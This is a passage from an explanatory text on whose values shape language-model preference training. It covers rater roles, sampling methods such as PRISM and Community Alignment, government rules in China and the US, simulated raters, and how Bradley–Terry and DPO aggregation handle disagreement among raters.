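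*Lawyers are Dishonest?* measured bias by running statements about groups defined by origin, gender, religion or profession through software that classifies the sentiment or regard a sentence expresses. It counted a statement as an overgeneralisation if the software classified it as clearly negative, like the example in the title, or clearly positive. It also compared how favourably the databases described different groups.

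The 38.6% figure is not the share of statements that are false or hateful, because the method could count a compliment to nurses as biased and miss a stereotype in neutral words, such as one about which sex does the cooking. Still, it found real slurs among the supposed facts. A developer who added such a database to a model's training data would teach the model the slurs along with the facts. Surveying more people would not remove a prejudice that most of them share, so someone has to decide which common beliefs a model should not learn.

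### Three roles for raters

Developers often leave such decisions to raters without saying what the raters' judgments are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, so their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

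The difference becomes clear when raters disagree, as in the earlier example where 100 raters split 60 to 40 in favour of the firm reply to the mother-in-law.

If the raters' job is to apply the developer's judgment, their ratings should be measured against what the developer wants. A developer whose policy is to help adults carry out their own lawful decisions without comment should hire people who apply that policy well, test them on replies it has already judged, and replace those who keep getting them wrong. In this case, the 40 have misunderstood the policy, and their backgrounds don't matter. Coyne considers complaints about unrepresentative raters misplaced here. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They described the model as aligned to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them.

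If the raters provide evidence about facts, such as which reply is more likely to end in a family breakdown or leave a frail woman without care, the developer needs people with relevant knowledge. Family mediators and nurses could help, and so could mothers-in-law and people who have lived with one. A few of the 40 may have seen a danger that everyone else missed, so the developer should ask for their reasons before outvoting them. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a certain position can often see harms that outsiders overlook. This calls for a wide range of raters, but groups don't have to be represented in proportion to their share of the population.

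To learn a community's views, a developer needs a representative sample of its members, who don't need any expertise. If the developer wants to know whether people in a certain country would find the firm reply disrespectful, the answer is the 60 to 40 split, and dropping the 40 would make it wrong. Low agreement among the raters isn't a sign of poor work, since the developer is trying to measure how much people disagree.

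If the raters have authority, they act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". The developer picks them at random from the people the model will affect, asks what the assistant should do, and accepts the result. Losing the vote doesn't make the 40 mistaken, and they may be owed something for losing, perhaps extra influence for a small group or a fair chance of winning on other questions.

Strimling and colleagues' results help distinguish the last two roles. If GPT-4.5 can estimate American opinion on etiquette better than any single American, a developer might not need many raters to find out what Americans think. But predicting people's opinions, however accurately, doesn't give them a say, so a developer that believes its raters have authority would still have to ask them.

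### Mixing the roles

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often combined in ways that undermine each other. A developer that recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with its staff gets ratings that accurately represent neither its own views nor the public's. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If a developer tells raters only to choose the more "harmless" reply, one may apply company policy, another her own conscience, and a third her guess about public opinion, so the training data mixes answers to three different questions.

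Some combinations work. If a developer wants its model to follow community standards, extending the developer's judgment means finding out what those standards are. Evidence and authority can also go together. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors have weighed the evidence and because they were selected by a fair procedure.

Coyne advises dividing the rating task into parts and choosing a role for the raters in each. He would leave style mostly to developers, since the product is theirs. He would ask knowledgeable people for evidence about a medicine's dose and the community for evidence about what is offensive, and he would give a representative body authority over political controversies. The mother-in-law's case involves several of these parts, because a reply to the user has a tone, makes claims about care, and may take a side on what families owe each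 other. Rating each part separately would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each should count. Coyne accepts that his proposal doesn't settle this, but points out that a single rating already combines the parts using weights that nobody chose.

His treatment of politics is harder to accept. One of his examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He grants that the question has a factual answer, but thinks the public should decide whether the model refuses, because that decision affects democratic legitimacy. A majority could then make a model withhold a plain fact. Someone who thinks people are entitled to accurate answers will not want this decided by a vote.

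### Fair process, experts and majorities

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives a reason to look for a fair procedure. He argues that people will continue to hold different moral beliefs, so developers' main task is to look for principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines.

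Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for aligning AI. One is to look for principles that many moral traditions already support for their own reasons, such as basic human rights. Another, from John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method.

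These approaches would help in different ways with the mother-in-law. Human rights would rule out locking her in or abandoning her, but they don't settle whether she should move in. Behind a veil of ignorance, people wouldn't know whether they would be the user or the mother-in-law, so they might favour an assistant that helps the user refuse and also asks where the mother-in-law will live. A vote would produce a definite answer but leave a large minority unhappy with it.

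Critics can reply that people also disagree about which procedure is fair. A believer who thinks scripture settles the duties of children has no obvious reason to accept a vote on them. Gabriel's approach doesn't remove this disagreement, but it may make it easier to manage. People who will never agree about family duties sometimes agree on how to live with the disagreement, as voters do when they accept the result of an election they lost.

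Others would rather rely on experts, and the case for doing so is good when training helps people find the answer to a question, such as whether a frail woman can safely live alone. Arguments for popular judgment often appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so a large crowd amplifies shared prejudice as much as shared knowledge. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, and Talat and colleagues objected to averaging moral judgments in Delphi because it makes the same assumption.

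An expert in ethics may reason better than other people but still have no right to decide for them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* therefore distinguishes whether a model's values are justified from whether they are politically legitimate. A developer could have experts inform a representative panel and let the panel decide. That answers the objection about legitimacy, although the experts could still influence the panel's decision by choosing what to tell it.

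Majority rule has a further problem when the same people always lose. Coyne notes that people accept losing a vote more easily when they can expect to win others. Preference training gives raters little assurance of that. Those who favour caring for parents at home may lose every comparison that involves an ageing parent, and they cannot campaign and try again as they could in a national election.

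One answer is to set some minimum protections that no vote can override. A developer could decide that the model must never demean an ethnic group or help someone abandon a dependent relative, whatever the majority of raters prefers, and let raters settle the rest. Delphi's developers did something similar when they checked their model against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But whoever writes the list of protections takes power away from the raters, and a long list would leave them little to decide. A short list of serious harms is easier to defend, since people with very different views have reason to want protection from those harms.

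A final worry is that consultation may be only for show. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizen participation in American cities, classed consultation without any assurance of influence as a form of tokenism. Public input exercises for AI are open to the same charge if the company chooses the questions, interprets the responses and can ignore them. Coyne adds that a company may use such an exercise to shed blame, by presenting a harmful answer as what the public wanted when the company kept control throughout. He compares this to what other philosophers call "agency laundering".

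A company that consults people without giving them power may still learn that a policy offends people it had not thought about, but it should describe the consultation as research and take responsibility for the result. If it claims that the public decided, it should commit before the vote to following the outcome, and publish any case in which it doesn't. Coyne thinks that companies can bind themselves in this way, much as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But a law usually protects such an agency, whereas a company can dismiss its raters whenever it likes.

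There is also an argument for leaving these decisions to developers, because a company that decides for itself can't blame anyone else when its model causes harm. But its staff are few and unelected, and people all over the world use its models.

### Rules set by governments

Some governments have taken part of the decision out of developers' hands. China and the United States have done so in very different ways.

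China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony, equality, patriotism and the rule of law. The measures forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Providers must also prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics when they choose training data and design models.

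A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 turned these duties into tests. Providers need at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about politics. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

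The Chinese government presents the measures as a way to develop AI while protecting national security and the public interest. Critics call the political provisions censorship because they prevent models from giving accurate or critical answers about the state. The measures can also affect models built in other countries when developers train them on a Chinese model's answers. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained on answers from DeepSeek R1 after filtering them.

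US President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means it is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market.

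Supporters argue that public servants need accurate tools and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for slanted ones. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers. Critics reply that treating DEI as a dogma is itself a political judgment, and that companies may alter the models they sell to everyone in order to keep federal contracts. The two sides can also disagree about what neutrality requires in a particular answer.

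The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued its guidance in December 2025. The guidance directs agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, including how the vendor trained the model and tested it for bias. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the vendor may have to pay to take the model out of service.

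## Recruiting raters and choosing what they see

A developer that wants human judgments has to recruit raters and find answers for them to judge. Early pools of raters could be very small. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues' *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Anthropic's preference data from 2022 contain 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each, all in English. The data don't link choices to raters, so if a few of the busiest raters thought that family always comes first, nobody could detect or correct for their influence.

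### Whom the models fit

Researchers soon looked for signs that models suit some people better than others. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün cite an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), as evidence of a bias towards people with more education and higher incomes.

A year later, Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang at Stanford asked whether post-training adds its own skew. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) reports that they tested models in nine languages, on the English of the United States, India and Nigeria, and on the values of seven countries, with questions such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. They found that current methods unintentionally steer many models towards Western tastes and values. Ryan isn't sure why. The English training text comes mainly from English-speaking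 countries, but the raters are often from Southeast Asia, so the Western lean probably doesn't just reflect the raters' opinions.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine open reward models on pairs of answers that people had rated for PRISM. They counted how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the person preferred. For each of nine attributes of the raters, they then measured the gap between the groups whose choices the model matched most and least often. Averaged over the nine models, the gap was about 12 percentage points for religion, 6 each for ethnicity and location, and 2.5 for gender.

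The figure for religion is less certain because a gap between two extremes tends to grow with the number of groups, and religion splits 1,500 people into about ten groups, some presumably very small. One reward model's religion gap of 10.1 points could still have been due to chance. The gaps by location are more reliable, since they were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. But PRISM's raters chose their own topics, so a reward model may also match a group less often because that group asked more contentious questions.

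Li and colleagues suspect that uneven pools of raters caused the gaps, but they can't check this because developers seldom document who did the rating. Two reward models built on the same base model but trained on different preference data had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points, which suggests that the data affect the gap.

The researchers also tried to repair two reward models by training them to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' viewpoints. The average gap in scores fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. Both models became worse at their main task, and the second model's score on ordinary chat fell from 91.6 to 81.8. GPT-4o wrote the groups' viewpoints, so the training didn't involve any new people.

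### Ways to choose a sample

A developer that wants new raters can choose them in several ways. The cheapest is a *convenience sample*, made up of whoever is easy to reach, such as contractors it already employs or visitors to a website. These raters can spot obvious faults, and they may be enough if the developer only wants them to apply its own policy. But the developer can't learn what a country's people think from a convenience sample, however large, because people who volunteer may differ from people who don't.

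*Quotas* reserve places for particular groups, for example half for women and a third for people over 55. This guarantees that the developer hears from each group, but the people who fill the places are still volunteers. People over 55 who choose to rate chatbots online for money may differ a lot from others their age.

A *representative sample* is meant to resemble the whole population. The surest way to get one is to draw names at random from a complete list, but this is rarely possible. Online survey companies instead match their participants to the census on several traits. A developer can use such a sample to estimate what share of a country would prefer the firm reply to the mother-in-law, as long as the participants resemble other people of the same age, sex, education and other matched traits.

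A developer can learn little about small groups from a representative sample. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of its members, and an estimate of their opinion will have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. *Oversampling* the group, by recruiting, say, 200 members, reduces the margin to about 7 points. The developer must then give each of them less weight when estimating the opinion of the whole country. Suppose the firm reply is preferred by 60% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the population and 20% of a group that makes up the other tenth. If the developer recruited equal numbers from each, the unweighted average would be a misleading 40%, while the weighted average would be 56%.

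For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results using census data. Each person talked with two unnamed models at once and said which was better. Out of 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over.

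Some of this movement in rank probably means little, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. The researchers also work for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for such studies and benefits if developers decide that careful sampling matters. Still, any developer can record raters' ages, and a pool of mostly young contractors would have ranked Magistral Medium higher than older users would.

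### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, did more than any other study to bring varied raters into the field. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. In other countries, they set up 33 separate national studies and limited the places in each, so that countries with many online workers wouldn't dominate the sample. The pool was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

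Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the rater's anonymised profile.

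People agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They gave an average rating of 54 to the importance of a model being aligned with values, but their answers varied widely.

Preferences between models also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so a regional difference based on a small sample may partly be noise.

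Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 participants from the American sample, picked the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. Groups of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the whole sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone in it.

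The choices of groups of 100 white participants suited the whole sample slightly better on average than those of representative groups, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer that checked only the average would conclude that the all-white pool was better. Even a varied pool can't please everyone. American participants shown their sample's most popular model alongside three others had only a 45% chance of choosing it.

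### Why the answers must vary too

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied how much this limits what a model can learn. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants to match each country's population. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in their own language and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's default. The researchers selected the other three so that two reflected opposing values and the third was balanced.

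They focused on two divides that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One separates traditional and religious values from secular and rational ones. The other separates survival values, which put economic and physical security first, from self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If a user says she is struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might suggest she turn to her faith for support, and a secular one might say that healing takes time.

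In every country, people's choices varied widely on both divides. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, 20 times each. In English, all 21 consistently favoured secular and self-expression values, and their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

The 41% figure is rough. GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and its labels matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time. The main analysis also excluded every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are. But the models all leaned the same way, which is a problem for anyone who collects preference data from the models' answers.

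A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose it scores replies to the woman who doesn't want her mother-in-law to move in as follows:

score = *a* × politeness + *b* × support for taking her in

The reward model has to learn *a* and *b* from raters' choices. In the standard method, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

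difference = *a* × (difference in politeness) + *b* × (difference in support)

If every reply helps the user refuse, the difference in support is zero and *b* disappears from the equation. A rater who cares about a couple's privacy and one who cares about duty to parents will both choose the politest refusal, so adding another thousand raters would improve the estimate of *a* but not of *b*. If one reply suggests how the family could live together, the two raters will choose differently, and the model can learn from their disagreement.

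Developers usually get several answers to a request by sampling repeatedly from one model with some randomness, which often produces near-identical answers. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their 21 models, an average of only 15% of sets of four contained an answer reflecting traditional values, and 30% contained one reflecting survival values. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

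To fix this, they asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them represent diverse values. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because when one answer takes a position, the others are less likely to take it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although they named neither in the request.

To test whether this affects learning, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: repeated samples from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from the same Llama model using the new method. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always preferred a given value, such as tradition. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to its choices, using DPO and three other methods.

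Models fine-tuned on either set of ordinary answers beat the originals on the chosen value only slightly more often than chance. Those fine-tuned on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time, so asking one model for variety was much more useful than sampling 21 models in the usual way. These win rates are weak evidence about real raters, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, and people care about more than one value at a time. But GPT-4o did both for all three sets, so the comparison between them is fair.

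This helps explain why Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data hardly changed models' stances until the researchers built pairs of answers that disagreed. It may also explain why participants in Petrova and colleagues' study called the two models equal on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but equal overall in only 10%. In a conversation about recipes or travel, two models may differ clearly in style without giving anyone a reason to prefer one model's ethics.

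The method does let the model's output determine what counts as diverse. If the model never generates a particular arrangement for the mother-in-law, raters can't choose it. Developers could ask some raters to write the answer they had hoped to see, then add it to the next round.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset from the same five countries. Its raters are not the people YouGov surveyed. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, so the survey represents the five countries much better than the dataset does. Zhang and colleagues compare it with two earlier collections:

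| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

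When ten people rate answers to the same prompt, a developer can see where they disagree. In 44% of comparisons, the rater also explained the choice, so a developer could tell whether someone rejected the firm reply for its tone or for its view of family duty.

### Whether demographics stand for values

Researchers who balance a pool of raters by age, gender and ethnicity assume that values differ between these groups. They do on average, but a person's group is a poor predictor of what that person thinks. Inferring an individual's views from their group's average is called the *ecological fallacy*. For example, white raters may be more likely to call African-American English toxic, but many of them will not.

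In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing a rater's demographic group helps a model that already has some of that rater's past judgments. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. One model learned each rater's habits separately. Another also had a component shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third used randomly assigned groups instead. The real groups gave no significant improvement over random groups or no groups. For example, the accuracy scores for women were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

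That result leaves open whether demographics help predict the ratings of a new person, about whom nothing else is known. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict a person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education. Demographics improved the predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, although an identification number for each person improved them much more. For new people, demographics made almost no difference. The gain for people in the training data came mainly from those with an unusual combination of traits, which let the model identify them individually.

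Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the same weakness in another way. Across ten sets of ratings, mostly of toxicity, politeness and similar qualities, raters' personal attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance; for judgments in Social Chemistry, the figure was 9.7%. Personal attributes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Some of these datasets, including the one on voting, record political attitudes as well as demographics, so the share due to demographics alone is smaller.

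Groups can really differ even when percentages are low like these. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question about how much grown children owe their parents. The answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages differ by 0.2. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within groups is 1, so group membership explains 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%, of the total variance.

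If we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their answers averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person from the group with the higher average will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, so guessing someone's view from their group would be only slightly better than tossing a coin.

The percentages also understate how much people's values matter. The same person might give a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow on a five-point scale, and no personal trait can explain that random variation. Hu and Collier add that their method ignores combinations of traits, such as being both young and religious. They suggest that personality, complex moral and political beliefs, and life experience may explain some of the remaining variation.

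### When a small gap matters

A gap between two groups can be too small to predict one person's view and still change what a model learns. Suppose everyone above the midpoint between the two groups' averages prefers the accommodating reply to the mother-in-law. About 54% of the higher group and 46% of the lower group would then prefer it. With a large pool of raters, a model trained on the higher group would learn that accommodation is better, and a model trained on the lower group would learn the reverse.

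Relative differences between groups also grow at the extremes. In the same example, about 2.9% of the higher group and 1.8% of the lower group lie more than two standard deviations above the midpoint. If these are the people who would find a flat refusal deeply insulting, they are about 60% more common in the higher group.

On some topics, average ratings differ more between groups. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite research in which LGBTQ people tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other raters did. They expect group membership to be more useful when the text is about that group, whereas their own data covered toxic comments of every kind.

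A pool of raters balanced by age and gender might include few people with experience of the topic, such as those who have cared for a frail parent, so a developer may have to recruit them separately. Demographic quotas still protect against leaving out a whole group by accident.

Asking people directly about their values should work better than guessing from demographics. But in PRISM, the priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with what they valued in actual conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models or the task design may explain this. Collecting many choices from each person is slower but gives more direct evidence, and the success of rater identification numbers in *Beyond Demographics* suggests that a model can learn a good deal about a rater this way.

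### Simulated raters

Human raters are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a person with a given background. A developer could then have a million replies rated by simulated raters with any mix of ages and ethnicities. But the method depends on background predicting opinion, and these studies found that link to be weak. Hu and Collier found that adding personal details to the prompt only modestly improved models' predictions of people's ratings. It worked much better on survey questions where background strongly predicts opinion. On those questions, one model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variance that a simple statistical model trained on people's real answers could explain.

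In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared simulated people with real ones. They recruited 3,200 Americans and had four models, including GPT-4, answer as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The models and the people answered open questions about immigration, healthcare, life as a member of their group and whether a message was toxic.

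All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically fell into three. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, whereas real participants disagreed about which pronouns to use and what being non-binary involves. A developer who relied on the simulated answers would miss disagreements within the group, which are much larger than most differences between groups.

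Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training models to produce likely text, which favours common answers. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't fix the problem, because the model began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The models' answers also sometimes read like an outsider's imitation of a group. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began by saying that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because web text rarely states its author's background, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Using a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote but didn't remove the problem.

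The four models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better, but Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as models learn the same way from the same kind of text. They found no sign of outsider imitation in rating tasks, such as judging toxicity, where the simulated groups hardly differed. Simulation is therefore less likely to insult anyone in these tasks, but it is also less useful to a developer who wants different perspectives.

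*Who Benefits from Alignment?* shows how circular the method can become. Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 synthetic Americans, trained Llama 3 on their preferences and concluded that people with more education benefited more. But Llama 3 had also generated those preferences, and it judged the results. The effect was tiny, with each step up in education adding 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not check it against real people.

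Wang and colleagues accept simulation in some cases, for example in a pilot study or when the material would distress human raters. A developer might use simulation to look for pairs of answers that could divide people, then pay people to rate those pairs.

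## Combining ratings that disagree

Raters will disagree about some replies however carefully a developer recruits them, but training needs one signal for each pair of replies. The rule that combines their judgments into that signal is called *aggregation*. For reward models, this rule usually comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From split ratings to one answer

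The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the chance that a rater prefers answer x to answer y:

chance that x beats y = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of x − reward of y

If d is 0, raters choose each answer half the time. If d is 2.2, they choose x 90% of the time. Training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. For a single pair with many ratings, this gives d = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to x. Liu and colleagues point out that the ratings determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predicted choices.

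Suppose x is the firm reply about the mother-in-law and y is the accommodating one. Of the raters, 70% care most about a couple's privacy and choose the firm reply 90% of the time. The other 30% put duty to parents first and choose it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 66%, so d is ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66. This value fits neither group, since d is 2.2 for the first and −2.2 for the second.

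Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on these rewards. If β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, the best possible result is:

new odds of x against y = starting odds × e^(d/β)

If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the firm reply are e^6.6, or about 760 to 1. It gives that reply over 99% of the time, although a third of the choices favored the other one.

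Recruiting more people from the smaller group hardly helps. If they had made up 10% of the pool, the odds would have been nearly four million to one, so tripling their share makes no difference a user would notice. If the groups are equally large, the pooled rate is 50%, d is zero and the model keeps its starting odds, as it would if every rater had tossed a coin. A more varied pool can therefore stop training from favoring the majority's answer, but it doesn't teach the model that there are two groups or what each wants.

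A heavier penalty makes the result less extreme. With β at 1, the model would give the firm reply 66% of the time, which matches the pooled rate. But the same penalty applies to every other pair, so if careless raters chose a dangerous reply over a safe one 5% of the time, the model would give the dangerous reply 5% of the time.

DPO uses the same formula, but with an implied reward for each answer:

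implied reward = β × ln(trained model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it)

DPO replaces d with the difference between two implied rewards, then adjusts the model until the raters' choices are as probable as possible. In this example, it would also end at 760 to 1.

### How other answers change the result

When raters compare more than two answers, the ranking of any two can depend on the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers that raters see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count.

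The rewards below come from one of their examples, with replies about the mother-in-law replacing its abstract answers. The two groups are the same size.

| Reply | Reward for the duty group | Reward for the privacy group | Average reward | Share of wins, first two replies only | Share of wins, all three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 49.8% | 68% |
| Firm | 1 | 9 | 5 | 50.2% | 57% |
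| Vague | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 25% |

With only the firm and accommodating replies, the firm one wins narrowly. Adding the vague reply, which might be just "every family is different", puts the accommodating reply first, although nobody has changed their mind about how the firm and accommodating replies compare. This happens because both groups prefer the accommodating reply to the vague one, while the duty group slightly prefers the vague reply to the firm one.

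Raters could exploit this rule. If the privacy group always chose the vague reply over the accommodating one, against its real preference, the accommodating reply would win only 49% of its comparisons and the firm reply would come first again. Paid raters who don't know how a developer uses their choices have little reason to do this, but volunteers from a campaign group might.

The ranking can also change when no new answer is added. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers swap places when a third goes from 2% to 4% of the answers in the data. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this, because it happens even with unlimited data. A developer that deliberately varies the answers, as the Community Alignment team did, also influences which one ranks first.

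To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each option. Showing some options more often than others could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. Most rankings were stable, but the researchers calculated these results from multiple-choice answers and did not ask anyone to compare two options.

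They also object that Borda count favours mediocre answers. Suppose one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium-length ones. The medium-length summary wins, although its average reward is the lowest. This is a good objection if the assistant can find out which length a user wants. If it has to give everyone the same summary, a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes may be better.

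### What anonymous ratings leave out

A developer might prefer the answer with the highest average reward, so that strong feelings count more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which saves the majority a little time but may keep a poorer student from going to college.

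Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can reliably rank answers by average reward if the choices are anonymous. In one of their examples, 90% of raters slightly prefer one reply. For them, its reward is 0.5 higher than the alternative's, so they choose it 62% of the time. The other 10% find it offensive. For them, its reward is 10.5 lower, so they almost never choose it. The reply wins 0.9 × 62%, or 56%, of all comparisons, but the average difference in reward is (0.9 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 10.5) = −0.6, so the model should avoid it.

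In a second hypothetical population, everyone slightly prefers the reply and chooses it 56% of the time. The average difference is about +0.24, so the model should give that reply. The anonymous records of the two populations are identical, so no method that works from them can get both right.

Average reward is also flawed because it treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, and someone can choose the shorter reply every time without caring much about length. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

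### Four remedies and their costs

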